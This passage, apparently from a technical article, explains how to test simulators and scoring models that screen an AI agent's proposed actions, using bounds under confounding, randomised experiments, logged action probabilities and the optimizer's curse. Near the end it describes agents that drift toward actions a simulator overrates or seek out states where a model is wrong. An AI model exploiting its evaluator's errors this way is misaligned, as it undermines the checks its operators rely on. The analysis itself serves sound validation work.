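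The group definitely includes the 300 incidents and might include any of the 100 without a first restart, so the method keeps all 400. The lower bound counts only the 80 known recoveries, giving 80/400 = 0.20. The upper bound adds the 160 incidents where the engineers departed from the plan, on the assumption that the plan would have worked in all of them, giving (80 + 160)/400 = 0.60. These bounds hold whichever of the 100 belong, because removing incidents that don't belong could only narrow the range. If none of the 100 belonged, the range would be 80/300 to 140/300, or about 0.27 to 0.47.

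For plans of any length, let N be the number of steps for which the recorded actions matched the plan. The method keeps a case if its observations stayed within the chosen ranges up to step N. The width of the bounds, as a share of the whole range of possible outcomes, is

1 − P(all actions matched the plan | the method kept the case).

In the example, 240 of the 400 incidents followed the plan, so the width is 0.40. Manski's bounds on the plan's success across all 1,000 incidents would be 0.76 wide, since only 240 of those followed it.

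Cornish and colleagues prove that their bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. They also show that when the observations are continuous, each group has to cover a range of values. For example, operators can ask about incidents with CPU load between 70 and 80 per cent after the first restart, but the data generally give no useful bound for a load of exactly 74.3 per cent.

### The test, step by step

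The full procedure turns these bounds into a test of a simulator:

1. Set aside a small part of the log and use it to choose what to test. Each test needs a plan, an outcome with a lowest and highest value, and a group of cases defined by ranges of observations.
2. Start the simulator from states recorded in the log, using each state at most once so that the runs are independent. Carry out the plan in the simulator, keep the runs that stay within the group's ranges, and average their outcomes.
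3. In the rest of the log, keep every case that stayed within those ranges for as long as its actions matched the plan. Where the actions departed from the plan, fill in the lowest possible outcome to estimate the lower bound and the highest to estimate the upper bound.
4. Add the margins for chance to the simulator's average and to both bounds.
5. Reject the simulator for this plan and group if its average is too high or too low even after the margins.
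6. Repeat for other plans, outcomes and groups, with a stricter threshold for each test so that the chance of any false rejection stays below 5 per cent.

In the example with two restarts, suppose that 400 simulated runs are still failing after ten minutes and 80 per cent of them recover after the second restart. Both margins are 0.068. The simulator's figure is at least 0.732 and the upper bound is at most 0.668, so the test rejects the simulator. The developers also learn that the simulator is too optimistic about a second restart after the first has failed.

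The procedure does not require access to the simulator's code or a model of the real system, but it does require the logged cases to be independent and to come from the same distribution. Logs from an online service may not be independent if one failure causes the next. The result also applies only while the real system behaves as it did during data collection.

### What the test found in a simulator of the human body

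Cornish and colleagues applied the test to Pulse, the simulator of the human body. They used hospital records of intensive care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The records gave 11,677 patient trajectories, each covering four hours in hourly steps. Every hour, doctors chose one of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and one of five for drugs that raise blood pressure, which made 25 possible actions.

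The researchers used 583 of the trajectories to choose what to test and ran the tests on the other 11,094. They grouped patients by sex, age, and whether the quantity in question was above or below its median. This gave 1,442 hypotheses, half about lower bounds and half about upper. They ran Pulse 26,115 times to get its forecasts.

The table shows the number of rejections for some of the quantities, with the number of tests in brackets.

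| Quantity | New bounds | Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 (94) | 1 (46) |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 (94) | 9 (46) |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 (94) | 0 (46) |
| Skin temperature | 10 (86) | 9 (46) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 (154) | 0 (46) |
| Heart rate | 0 (162) | 0 (46) |

Cornish and colleagues report rejections for ten quantities. Their detailed results list nine for the new bounds, and the tenth appears to be oxygen pressure in arterial blood, for which only Manski's bounds produced a rejection. The new bounds produced 85 rejections in total, and Manski's produced 22 from about half as many tests. The new bounds produced 281 rejections with a less cautious method of calculating the margins, which is only approximately valid.

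Pulse consistently gave values that were too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. A practitioner could rely less on these outputs, and a developer could start by correcting them.

The rejections may come from wrong starting values rather than wrong treatment effects. In the version tested, users could set a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood pressures, and Pulse set everything else to default values. Eight of the nine quantities with rejections under the new bounds were ones users could not set. Pulse may therefore have started many patients with the wrong blood chemistry but simulated their response to the drugs reasonably well. Its forecasts for these patients were wrong either way, but correcting the starting values would be a different repair from correcting the treatment effects.

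Simply comparing Pulse with the records would not have predicted some of the test results. Cornish and colleagues show two combinations of treatment and patient group for blood bicarbonate. In one, the simulated averages were close to those of patients who had received the treatment, yet the test rejected Pulse in the first hour. In the other, the averages were further apart, but the test did not reject Pulse at any hour. For glucose, two comparisons looked almost identical, but the test rejected Pulse in only one.

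The width of the bounds depends on the share of patients in the group who received the treatment. If nearly all of them did, hidden confounding can explain little of the gap between the simulator's predictions and the observed outcomes, so even a small gap may be enough to reject the simulator. If few did, even a large gap may be due to differences between the patients who received the treatment and those who did not.

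### How much a wrong simulator can get away with

With the original invented log and 1,000 simulated runs, the test does not reject any forecast for restarts between about 0.34 and 0.90. It can detect gross errors, but an engineer could have ruled out many of those without it. Cornish and colleagues accept this limitation because they would rather draw no conclusion than a misleading one.

The bounds are widest for unusual actions. If the engineers had tried some action in only 2 per cent of incidents, the bounds on its success rate would be 0.98 wide, and almost any forecast would pass. The test is therefore least able to catch bad forecasts when an agent proposes actions that people rarely took.

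Further assumptions narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each narrows it. For example, the operators might assume that a restart never prevents a recovery that would have happened anyway. The 135 incidents that recovered without a restart would then also have recovered with one, which raises the lower bound. The operators might also assume that the incidents without a restart were, on average, no easier to fix by restarting than those that were restarted, so at most 70 per cent of them would have recovered with a restart.

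| Assumption | Range for P(recovery \| do(restart)) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| A restart never prevents a recovery | 0.555 to 0.82 |
| Unrestarted incidents were no easier to fix by restarting | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| Both | 0.555 to 0.70 |

Both assumptions hold on average in the invented example, but the operators can't verify them from the log. The claim that restarts are harmless is questionable when thousands of waiting requests could bring the service down again.

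Operators can also use something that affected the engineers' choices but had no other influence on recovery. Suppose two teams took turns on call, and the rota had nothing to do with the faults. One team restarted the service in 400 of its 500 incidents, and it recovered in 260 of these, so Manski's bounds on the recovery rate if every incident had led to a restart are 0.52 to 0.72. The other team restarted it in 200 of its 500, with 160 recoveries, which gives 0.32 to 0.92. Both ranges should contain the same true rate, so it must lie where they overlap, between 0.52 and 0.72.

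*Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that researchers who report only bounds may miss other information in the data. Here, the service recovered in 58 per cent of all the first team's incidents and 53 per cent of the cautious team's. If the first team would have restarted the service whenever the cautious team would, the extra 5 points came from the 40 per cent of incidents in which only the first team would restart it. In those incidents, a restart raised the chance of recovery by about 5/0.40 = 12.5 points. This estimate is uncertain by about 15 points either way and does not apply to the other incidents. It is still a good reason to doubt a simulator that predicts an average effect of 36 points, even though the simulator's forecast of 0.70 lies within the bounds.

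### Limiting the strength of hidden confounding

*Sensitivity analysis* is a compromise between assuming no hidden confounding and allowing any amount of it. Analysts set a limit on how strong the confounding could be, calculate the range of forecasts that could be correct within that limit, and repeat with other limits.

*Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) describes two common ways to state the limit. Paul Rosenbaum's parameter Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of receiving the action can differ between two cases with the same recorded facts. Zhiqiang Tan's parameter Λ is the largest factor by which those odds can differ from the odds implied by the recorded facts alone. In the invented log, the odds of a restart were 9 to 1 for mild faults, 3 to 7 for severe ones and 3 to 2 overall. To allow for severity, Γ would have to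 be at least 21 and Λ at least 6. A value large enough for one parameter may be much too small for the other.

Tan's limit also restricts how different the unrestarted incidents can be. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) writes the model as a ratio of outcome probabilities. Any outcome of a restart can be at most Λ times as likely, and at least 1/Λ times as likely, in the unrestarted incidents as in the restarted ones. Of the restarted incidents, 70 per cent recovered and 30 per cent did not. If Λ is 2, a restart would have failed in between 15 and 60 per cent of the unrestarted incidents, so between 40 and 85 per cent would have recovered. The range for the correct forecast is then

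0.42 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.58 to 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.76.

Other values of Λ give the following ranges, leaving aside the margins for chance:

| Λ | Range for P(recovery \| do(restart)) |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.51 to 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.42 to 0.82 |

The last row is Manski's range, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) also treats as the worst case. The analysis also shows how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If Λ is 2, restarting works at least 58 per cent of the time and leaving the service alone works at most 54 per cent, so restarting helps on average. The two ranges begin to overlap when Λ reaches about 2.2. An operator who believes hidden confounding is weaker than this can conclude that restarts help on average, which Manski's bounds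 could never establish.

The danger is choosing a limit that is too low. If the operators set Λ to 1.5, they would reject the correct forecast of 0.60 and keep the wrong one of 0.70. Cornish and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as an extension of their test, but note that this danger makes the extension less robust. For plans with several actions, *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023) derives bounds from limits on the confounding at each step, so the analysts must choose more than one limit.

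Recorded factors can help set a limit on how strong hidden confounding might be. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) limits the average strength of the confounding instead of its maximum, which can give narrower ranges and makes it easier to calibrate the limit against recorded factors. The operators could, for example, leave traffic out of the analysis and see how much the odds of a restart seem to change. If they change by a factor of 1.3, the operators might consider 2 a cautious limit for anything hidden. But this assumes that the hidden factor is not much stronger than the recorded ones, and in the invented log, severity mattered more to the engineers than anything they wrote down.

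The operators cannot reject the forecast of 0.70 at any value of Λ, because every range in the table allows for no hidden confounding. To show that the forecast is wrong, they need information from outside the log, such as the severity of the faults or the results of restarts that the engineers did not choose.

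## What do experiments settle, and what do they leave open?

The operators of the invented service could test the forecast of 0.70 by tossing a coin for each of the next 200 incidents, restarting the service on heads and leaving it alone on tails. The toss doesn't depend on the fault's severity, so the two groups should have a similar mix of mild and severe faults. This works even if nobody has recorded severity or knows that it matters.

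With 100 incidents in each group, we would expect 60 recoveries after a restart and 45 without one, a difference of 15 percentage points, give or take 14. That result would rule out the 36-point difference in the log, along with any simulator that predicts an effect that large. But it would barely show that restarts help, and about four in ten experiments of this size would fail to show it.

Laudy gives a formula for the number of randomised cases needed to detect an error of size Δ in a simulator's predicted effect:

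n ≥ 4σ²(z_(α/2) + z_β)² / Δ².

For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance σ² is at most 0.25. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the squared bracket is about 7.85. Detecting the wrong simulator's 21-point error therefore takes about 180 incidents, and detecting a 5-point error takes about 3,100.

### A simulator of blood sugar, checked against a trial

Developers have rarely used trials in this way. The review *Next-generation, personalised, model-based critical care medicine* counts only two cases in which researchers tested simulated patients by cross-validation between groups, and suggests this method may be the most rigorous form of validation. *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control* (Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues, 2010) reports such a test, using a simulator of blood glucose in intensive care patients.

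Their simulator has three equations, for blood glucose, blood insulin and the delayed effect of insulin. One parameter, insulin sensitivity, measures how strongly a patient's glucose responds to insulin, and the researchers estimated a new value for every hour of each patient's stay. To simulate a different treatment, they kept these hourly values and changed the insulin doses. This assumes that a patient's sensitivity would have been the same under other doses.

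The Glucontrol trial randomly assigned patients to one of two dosing rules. Rule A aimed for a glucose level of 4.4 to 6.1 millimoles per litre, and rule B for 7.8 to 10.0. Chase and colleagues simulated rule A on virtual patients built from group B's records and compared the results with group A's real measurements. They then did the reverse. The simulated results were within 1 to 10 per cent of the clinical data. Forecasts one hour ahead had median errors of 4.3 per cent in group A and 2.8 per cent in group B, less than the 7 to 12 per cent error of a typical glucose sensor.

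The simulator also fitted its calibration data to within 0.25 per cent, but that is weak evidence. The researchers estimated sensitivity for 29,777 hours from only 7,391 glucose measurements, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The comparison between groups is much better evidence. Median glucose was 6.3 in group A and 8.2 in group B, which is 30 per cent higher, so even a 10 per cent error is small compared with the difference between the rules.

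The comparison was not fully randomised, however. Each group began with 175 patients, but the researchers excluded 33 from group A and 106 from group B because they had received no insulin, had too few glucose measurements, or had gone more than 48 hours with little or no recorded carbohydrate. Group B presumably lost more patients because rule B starts insulin only at a glucose level of 10, so those who remained were probably the ones with higher glucose. The two groups were still similar in weight, severity of illness and initial glucose, though group A was slightly older. The simulator also predicts glucose, not survival, so it can't show which target is better for patients.

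The operators of the invented service could copy this design by calibrating the simulator only on randomised incidents without a restart, then using it to forecast recoveries in those with one. A simulator can pass this test only if the experts' account of what a restart does is roughly right.

### When the log records the agent's probabilities

An agent's log can sometimes replace a separate experiment. A language model usually chooses its output partly at random, and operators can save its full input. If the log records everything the agent acted on and the probability of each action, the agent's choices are as useful as random assignments with known probabilities.

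Operators can then estimate how well a different *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, would have done. The usual method is *inverse-probability weighting*:

V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(a_i | x_i) / π_b(a_i | x_i)] × y_i.

Here x_i is what the agent saw in incident i, a_i is the action it took, and y_i is 1 if the service recovered and 0 otherwise. The agent chose that action with probability π_b, and the new policy would choose it with probability π. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method needs only the observed outcomes and the action probabilities, so it does not depend on an accurate simulator.

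Suppose the log of 1,000 incidents came from an agent instead of the engineers. The agent saw and recorded the severity of each fault, and it restarted the service with probability 0.9 for mild faults and 0.3 for severe ones. The new policy is to restart every time, so π is 1 for restarts and 0 otherwise. The 360 recoveries from mild faults count as 360/0.9 = 400, and the 60 from severe faults count as 60/0.3 = 200. The estimate is 600/1,000 = 0.60, which is correct.

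The method becomes unreliable when the log contains few of the actions the new policy would take. If the agent had restarted only 1 per cent of severe faults, the log would contain about 5 such restarts, each weighted to count as 100 incidents. One more recovery among them would raise the estimate by 10 percentage points. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this, but Taufiq notes that a cap introduces bias. If 2 of the 5 restarts worked and the analysts capped each weight at 20, the estimate would fall from 0.60 to 0.44.

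Plans with several actions make this worse, because the probabilities multiply. If an agent chooses between two actions at random ten times, only about one episode in 1,000 follows any given plan. Spreading the probability evenly over many actions can also be wasteful. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* gives a small-sample example where uniform randomisation often leads to estimates near zero or one. Operators who know which policy they want to evaluate should give more probability to the actions that policy would take.

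Getting the probabilities can be difficult too. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that the probability of a language model's output can in principle be computed, but how reliable the result is depends on the provider's software interface. An agent can also write the same restart command in many ways, and the operators would need to add up the probabilities of them all. It is simpler to have ordinary software choose randomly among the agent's proposals and record the probability of each.

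Without such records, researchers have to estimate the probabilities or use a method that doesn't need them. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimates them with a fitted model and caps the weights at 50. It does not claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-term value. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the probabilities as unknown and trains a simulator on the log to predict what a new agent would experience. This avoids the weights, but researchers then have to validate the simulator.

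### When an engineer approves each action

Human approval can bring confounding back even if the agent's proposals are random. Suppose the agent proposes a restart in a random half of 1,000 incidents. An engineer reads the error messages, then approves 90 per cent of the 250 proposals for mild faults and 30 per cent of the 250 for severe ones. Recovery follows 180 of the 225 restarts for mild faults and 30 of the 75 for severe ones. The overall recovery rate after a restart is 210/300, or 70 per cent, the same as in the original log.

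*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem, in which the person deciding sees information missing from the data, and derives a range of possible answers instead of a single one. The same problem arises if the agent consults something that the log omits, such as a live dashboard.

The operators can still compare incidents with and without a proposal, because the proposals were random. Counting both approved and refused proposals, about 55.5 per cent of incidents with a proposal recover, compared with 45 per cent of those without. Proposing a restart to this engineer raises recovery by 10.5 percentage points. She approved 60 per cent of the proposals, so the restarts she approved raised recovery by 10.5/0.60 = 17.5 points. The operators can't tell from these data what a restart would do in the incidents where she refused one.

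### Actions that the screening step rejects

A screening step tends to expose forecasts that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic, because rejected actions never run. Suppose the simulator predicts that a restart will clear 20 per cent of severe faults, when the true figure is 40. About 30 per cent clear without a restart, so the screening step rejects every proposal to restart during a severe fault. Each rejection lowers the service's chance of recovery, but no restart runs to reveal the error. If the simulator were too optimistic instead, the failed restarts would soon appear in the log.

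Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where courts can observe whether a defendant misses a hearing or commits another crime before trial only if a judge releases that person. The problem also affects software that learns from its own decisions. In *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), Wang, Qu and colleagues propose using a predictor that takes little compute to score an AI system's possible actions. The system would carry out the actions that score above a threshold, and the results would update the predictor. An action that scores too low is not carried out, so it produces no result to correct its score. Wang and colleagues warn that their approach does not replace exploration when the predictor is uncertain.

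Retraining only on the accepted cases doesn't solve the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this a naive solution and gives an example in which a range of models would accept the same cases, all with the same outcome, so the data can't show which model is better.

Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of patients with brain injuries or similar conditions, uses observed outcomes where these are certain and clinicians' judgements of what would have happened where they are not. This is reasonable when nothing better exists, but the experts who judge a hand-built simulator's rejected actions may hold the same mistaken beliefs that they built into it.

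### Letting some rejected actions run

A more direct remedy is to run a random sample of the rejected actions. Out of 500 severe faults, the operators might restart the service in 50 chosen at random. If the true recovery rate were 40 per cent, they would expect 20 recoveries, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, which is enough to reject the simulator's figure of 20 per cent. If the simulator were right, the experiment would have led to about 5 fewer recoveries.

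Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong pattern, and recommends choosing claims partly at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be picked. Operators can likewise vary the sampling rate with the score, provided they record the rate and never set it to zero for actions they want to learn about.

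*Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to spend a limited budget when the worst outcomes are the concern. It ranks additional groups of outcomes by how much each would narrow the range of possible risk per unit of cost. The operators could use this ranking to decide which kinds of rejected action to sample first.

Random approval is defensible only when a mistake does little harm and can be reversed. A failed restart may delay customers by another hour, but it would be absurd to delete a database to check whether the simulator was right to reject the deletion. As Taufiq notes, even ordinary trials can be expensive, slow or ethically problematic. Nobody should randomise the actions where a mistake would be severe, and these are often the actions for which a wrong score would do the most damage. Good results on restarts also provide little evidence about deletions. Laudy expects accuracy to carry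 over between variations of the same kind of action, such as two doses of one drug, but not to an action unlike any the simulator has been tested on.

A staged rollout limits the damage an action can do by trying it on a few machines before all of them. The operators should still pick those machines at random. If they started on quiet nights and moved to peak hours later, they would confuse the effect of the action with the effect of traffic. A small stage can also mislead because the machines share work. If one machine out of a hundred restarts, the other ninety-nine can take its requests, but if all hundred restart at once, no machine is left to take them.

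### Testing arrows by changing their causes

Experiments can also test the causal graph behind a simulator. If the graph is correct, then when an experiment changes one variable, every variable that isn't downstream of it in the graph should stay the same on average.

The invented chain is traffic → CPU load → latency → error rate. Suppose the operators pick 100 of 200 ten-minute periods at random and add machines in those periods to reduce CPU load. If the chain is right, latency and errors fall but traffic does not change. If the reversed chain is right, traffic changes instead. This experiment can therefore distinguish the two graphs, which independence tests can't.

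If both latency and traffic fall, neither chain is right. Perhaps users retry failed requests, as in the first section, so fewer errors lead to fewer retries. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) points out that operators of services made of many small components already intervene in suitable ways, such as re-routing traffic or cutting off a failing component with a circuit breaker.

*Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a missing arrow between two variables that are also connected through a third. The experts' chain has no direct arrow from traffic to latency. To test this, the operators would increase traffic, then add machines until CPU load returns to its earlier value. If latency does not also return to its earlier value, the graph is wrong. Zhang and colleagues proved, with software that checks every step, that this conclusion follows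 if each intervention changes only what it is meant to change.

That condition is hard to meet in practice. New machines may start without stored data and answer slowly at first, which would make a correct graph fail the test. The proof also ignores random variation, so operators of a real service would need to repeat the test and compare averages. Passing the test doesn't prove that the graph is right, because traffic may slow requests directly once the network link is nearly full, and a test at half capacity would miss this.

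### How many incidents does a restart make worse?

As with the two groups of patients in the first section, even a perfect experiment can't show how many cases an action harms, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the action. Suppose the operators know from millions of randomised incidents that exactly 60 per cent recover after a restart and 45 per cent without one. A restart does harm when the service would have recovered without it but doesn't recover after it.

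A harmed incident must be among the 45 per cent that would recover without a restart and also among the 40 per cent that don't recover with one. If p_1 and p_0 are the recovery rates with and without a restart, the limits are

max(0, p_0 − p_1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p_0, 1 − p_1).

The share of incidents that a restart harms can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent. If a restart harms none, it rescues 15 per cent, and if it harms 40 per cent, it rescues 55 per cent.

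Recording more about each incident can narrow this range. If the results list mild and severe faults separately, a restart can do harm in at most 20 per cent of the mild faults and 30 per cent of the severe ones, which lowers the overall maximum from 40 to 25 per cent.

A simulator can produce an exact figure for an action's effect on each incident by running the incident twice, with and without the action, using the same random numbers. But the figure depends on how the program uses those numbers, and outcome data can't be used to check that. Laudy gives an example in which higher outcomes are better and outcomes are normally distributed, with a mean of 6 under treatment, a mean of 5 without it, and a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. Two simulators reproduce these distributions exactly, but the treatment harms 13 per cent of people in the simulator where each person's two outcomes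 have a correlation of 0.9, and 39 per cent in the one where the correlation is −0.5. Both simulators would pass all the same tests, including comparison with a randomised trial.

In this example, about 80 per cent of people could each lose a tiny amount while the other 20 per cent gain about 5 points each, without changing either distribution. Laudy's figure of 40 per cent for the maximum share harmed is therefore too low. It is the figure for a correlation of −1, and other kinds of dependence allow more.

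### Five levels of validation

Laudy's *Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, an April 2026 preprint, sorts the possible checks into five levels by the claims they can support.

| Level | What developers check | What passing supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The overall distribution of outcomes under each action | The average effect, though errors in different groups may cancel out |
| 1 | The same distributions within recorded groups | Average effects for those groups |
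| 2 | The forecast for each individual under the action taken | Forecasts for the other action, if accuracy carries over |
| 3 | The predicted effect against a randomised trial or a credible substitute | The average effect, and evidence that accuracy does carry over |
| 4 | How results change with the assumed link between a person's two outcomes, and whether the simulator shows no effect where none exists | A measure of how much individual claims depend on assumptions |

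Levels 0 to 2 compare the simulator only with the outcomes of actions that people took, so using them to judge an action's effect also requires assuming that the simulator's accuracy carries over to actions those people did not take. If a simulator passes these levels but fails Level 3, Laudy concludes that its accuracy does not carry over. No level can validate a claim about the share of people harmed.

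When the data are confounded, testing the levels in order can lead developers to reject the correct simulator. Under Laudy's protocol, developers stop if a simulator fails Level 0. The correct simulator fits the original invented log worse than the wrong one, so developers would probably discard the correct one before reaching the trial. Operators who have randomised incidents should therefore use them for the lower levels too. Laudy also states that no simulator based on a language model has yet been fully validated with the framework for any specific causal question.

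### Replaying what an agent did

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) tries to answer an individual counterfactual for an agent that configures a mobile phone network. An operator asks for a configuration in ordinary language, a language model turns the request into settings, and the network runs with them. The operator then wants to know what would have happened with a different request under the same conditions.

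Their method follows Pearl's three steps of inferring the noise, changing the action and replaying:

1. Keep the random numbers that the language model used to choose its words.
2. Infer the network's random conditions from its observed performance, using a neural network trained on runs of a digital twin.
3. Change the request and run the language model again with the same random numbers, which gives new settings.
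4. Run the twin with the new settings and the inferred conditions, and have the language model report the result.

In 100 test cases, the replay method's average error in predicted data speed was 0.15. Running the new request on the twin with fresh random conditions gave an error of 0.33. Running it on the network itself still gave an error of 0.28, because conditions had changed. A language model compared the written reports with the true answer and preferred the replay method's report in 92 cases.

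Farzaneh and colleagues also generate several possible reports and use past cases to calibrate when to stop. With high confidence, the set contains at least one acceptable report at a rate the operator chooses. The calibration needs cases in which the true counterfactual is known, and they had these only because their "real" network was a simulator, which they reran with the same random seed. The twin was a simplified version of that simulator, and its errors grew as they simplified it further. Nobody can rerun a physical network under exactly the same conditions, so its operators would have no true counterfactuals for calibrating the method or measuring its error.

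## Does a model that predicts well also pick good actions?

A scoring model can predict well on average in an experiment and still lead an agent to a bad action. The screening step uses the scores to rank candidate actions and check whether each one clears a threshold. A forecast error, however large, matters only if it changes the ranking or whether an action clears the threshold.

Suppose the agent in the invented example can also undo the latest software update, which would lead to recovery in 65 per cent of incidents. Two simulators forecast the chance of recovery as follows:

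| Option | True chance | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the service alone | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Restart it | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Undo the update | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Average error | | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Simulator A is far more accurate than Simulator B, but it ranks the two best options in the wrong order. An agent that follows its scores restarts the service and loses 5 percentage points. This loss is the *regret*, the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the chosen one. Simulator B underestimates every option by the same 15 points, so it ranks them correctly and its regret is zero.

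Simulator A is better if the screening step accepts only options with at least a 55 per cent chance of recovery. The true chances for restarting and for undoing the update both meet that threshold. Both options pass under simulator A's scores, but neither passes under simulator B's, so the service stays down. The operators can't tell from the average error which of these mistakes to expect.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn which actions earn a reward, call this problem objective mismatch. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that researchers fit a model to predict well, then use it to maximise a reward that played no part in the fitting. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) adds that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose the errors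 of an inaccurate one. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in their survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen.

### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose an agent has ten candidate actions, each with a 60 per cent chance of leading to recovery. The simulator's estimates of that chance are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 68 per cent, because the agent is picking the action the simulator overrates most. With a hundred candidates, the highest estimate will average about 73 per cent.

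Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score among equally good candidates is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither normal errors nor equally good candidates. Let v be an action's true value and s its score. Call the chosen action c and the truly best action b. Since c has the highest score, s_c ≥ s_b, and since b is truly best, v_c ≤ v_b. Therefore

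s_c − v_c ≥ s_b − v_b.

If the scores are correct on average, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the overestimate of the chosen action, therefore averages at least zero.

There is also an upper limit. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove that with M candidates and independent errors of any shape, the highest score exceeds the best true value by at most

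√((M − 1) / 2M) × √V

on average, where V is the sum of the error variances. For the ten candidates above, this is about 0.11, so no pattern of independent errors could push the average highest score beyond about 0.71.

When all the candidates are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is chosen, but scoring errors can still let an action pass the screening step when it should fail. If the step requires a score of 0.70, a single action truly worth 0.60 has about a 2 per cent chance of passing by error. The chance that at least one passes is 21 per cent with ten such actions and 90 per cent with a hundred. Resubmitting after each rejection also raises the chance of a false pass. The plant controllers in the second section could retry five times after a failed first attempt, and six attempts with independent errors would give a 13 per cent chance of a false pass.

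Training an agent to get high scores has a similar effect, even without an explicit list of candidates. Training reinforces high-scoring actions, whether they are good or the simulator overrates them. The agent will then tend to propose more actions that the simulator overrates, so a validation done on its proposals from before training no longer applies to its new ones.

Unusual actions make this worse, because a simulator's errors are usually larger where its developers had little data. Suppose 90 of the hundred candidates are familiar, with typical errors of 0.02, and 10 are unusual, with typical errors of 0.15. All still have a true value of 0.60. The best familiar action will score about 0.65 and the best unusual one about 0.83, so the agent will almost always choose an unusual action.

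### Better comparisons and more sceptical scores

The effect shrinks when some candidates are clearly better than others. Suppose three candidates are truly worth 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, with errors of 0.05. The agent picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and the score of the candidate it picks is too high by 0.027 on average. The original paper implied an excess of only 0.011 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation.

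The overestimate of the winner's score also shrinks when the candidates share their errors. If the simulator is wrong about how fast the database runs, it may misjudge every restart option by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Viakhirev and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by selecting the best of eight configurations of a language model. They had 64 exam-style questions and compared giving each configuration 8 of its own with giving all eight the same 64. With separate questions, the winner's reported accuracy was 18.9 percentage points above the highest true accuracy among the eight, compared with 3.1 points when the questions were shared. Across all their experiments, sharing reduced this overestimate by a median factor of 4.9.

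Sharing helps partly because each configuration can be used to answer more questions. The operators of the invented service could share too, by simulating every candidate action from the same logged starting states with the same random numbers. This removes much of the noise from the comparison, but it doesn't correct a mistake in how the simulator models a particular action.

In the experiment with separate questions, the reported accuracy was 18.9 points too high, but the regret was only 2.5 points. A choice can therefore be fairly good even when its score is badly inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments with several options, argues that the right correction depends on whether a decision-maker wants an honest estimate for the chosen option or the least regret.

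Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat scores sceptically and pull each one towards what the operators expected beforehand. Suppose the operators believe that the true values of such actions vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a score's error has standard deviation σ, and everything is normally distributed, the adjusted score is

0.60 + [0.05² / (0.05² + σ²)] × (score − 0.60).

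The unusual action that scored 0.83 with an error of 0.15 drops to about 0.62. The familiar action that scored 0.65 with an error of 0.02 drops only to about 0.64, so the agent now chooses it.

Ben-Haim questions where the probability distributions would come from, and proposes choosing the action whose score could be wrong by the largest multiple of its typical error and still meet a required minimum. If the minimum is 0.55, the familiar action has a margin of 5 times its typical error and the unusual one has a margin of less than 2 times. This method avoids stating a prior belief, but it still needs an estimate of each action's typical error, and operators know least about the typical errors of unusual actions.

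### A close fit and a worthless choice

All of this assumes that each action's score is right on average, which is false if one of the simulator's functions is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a constructed example that we can apply to the invented service.

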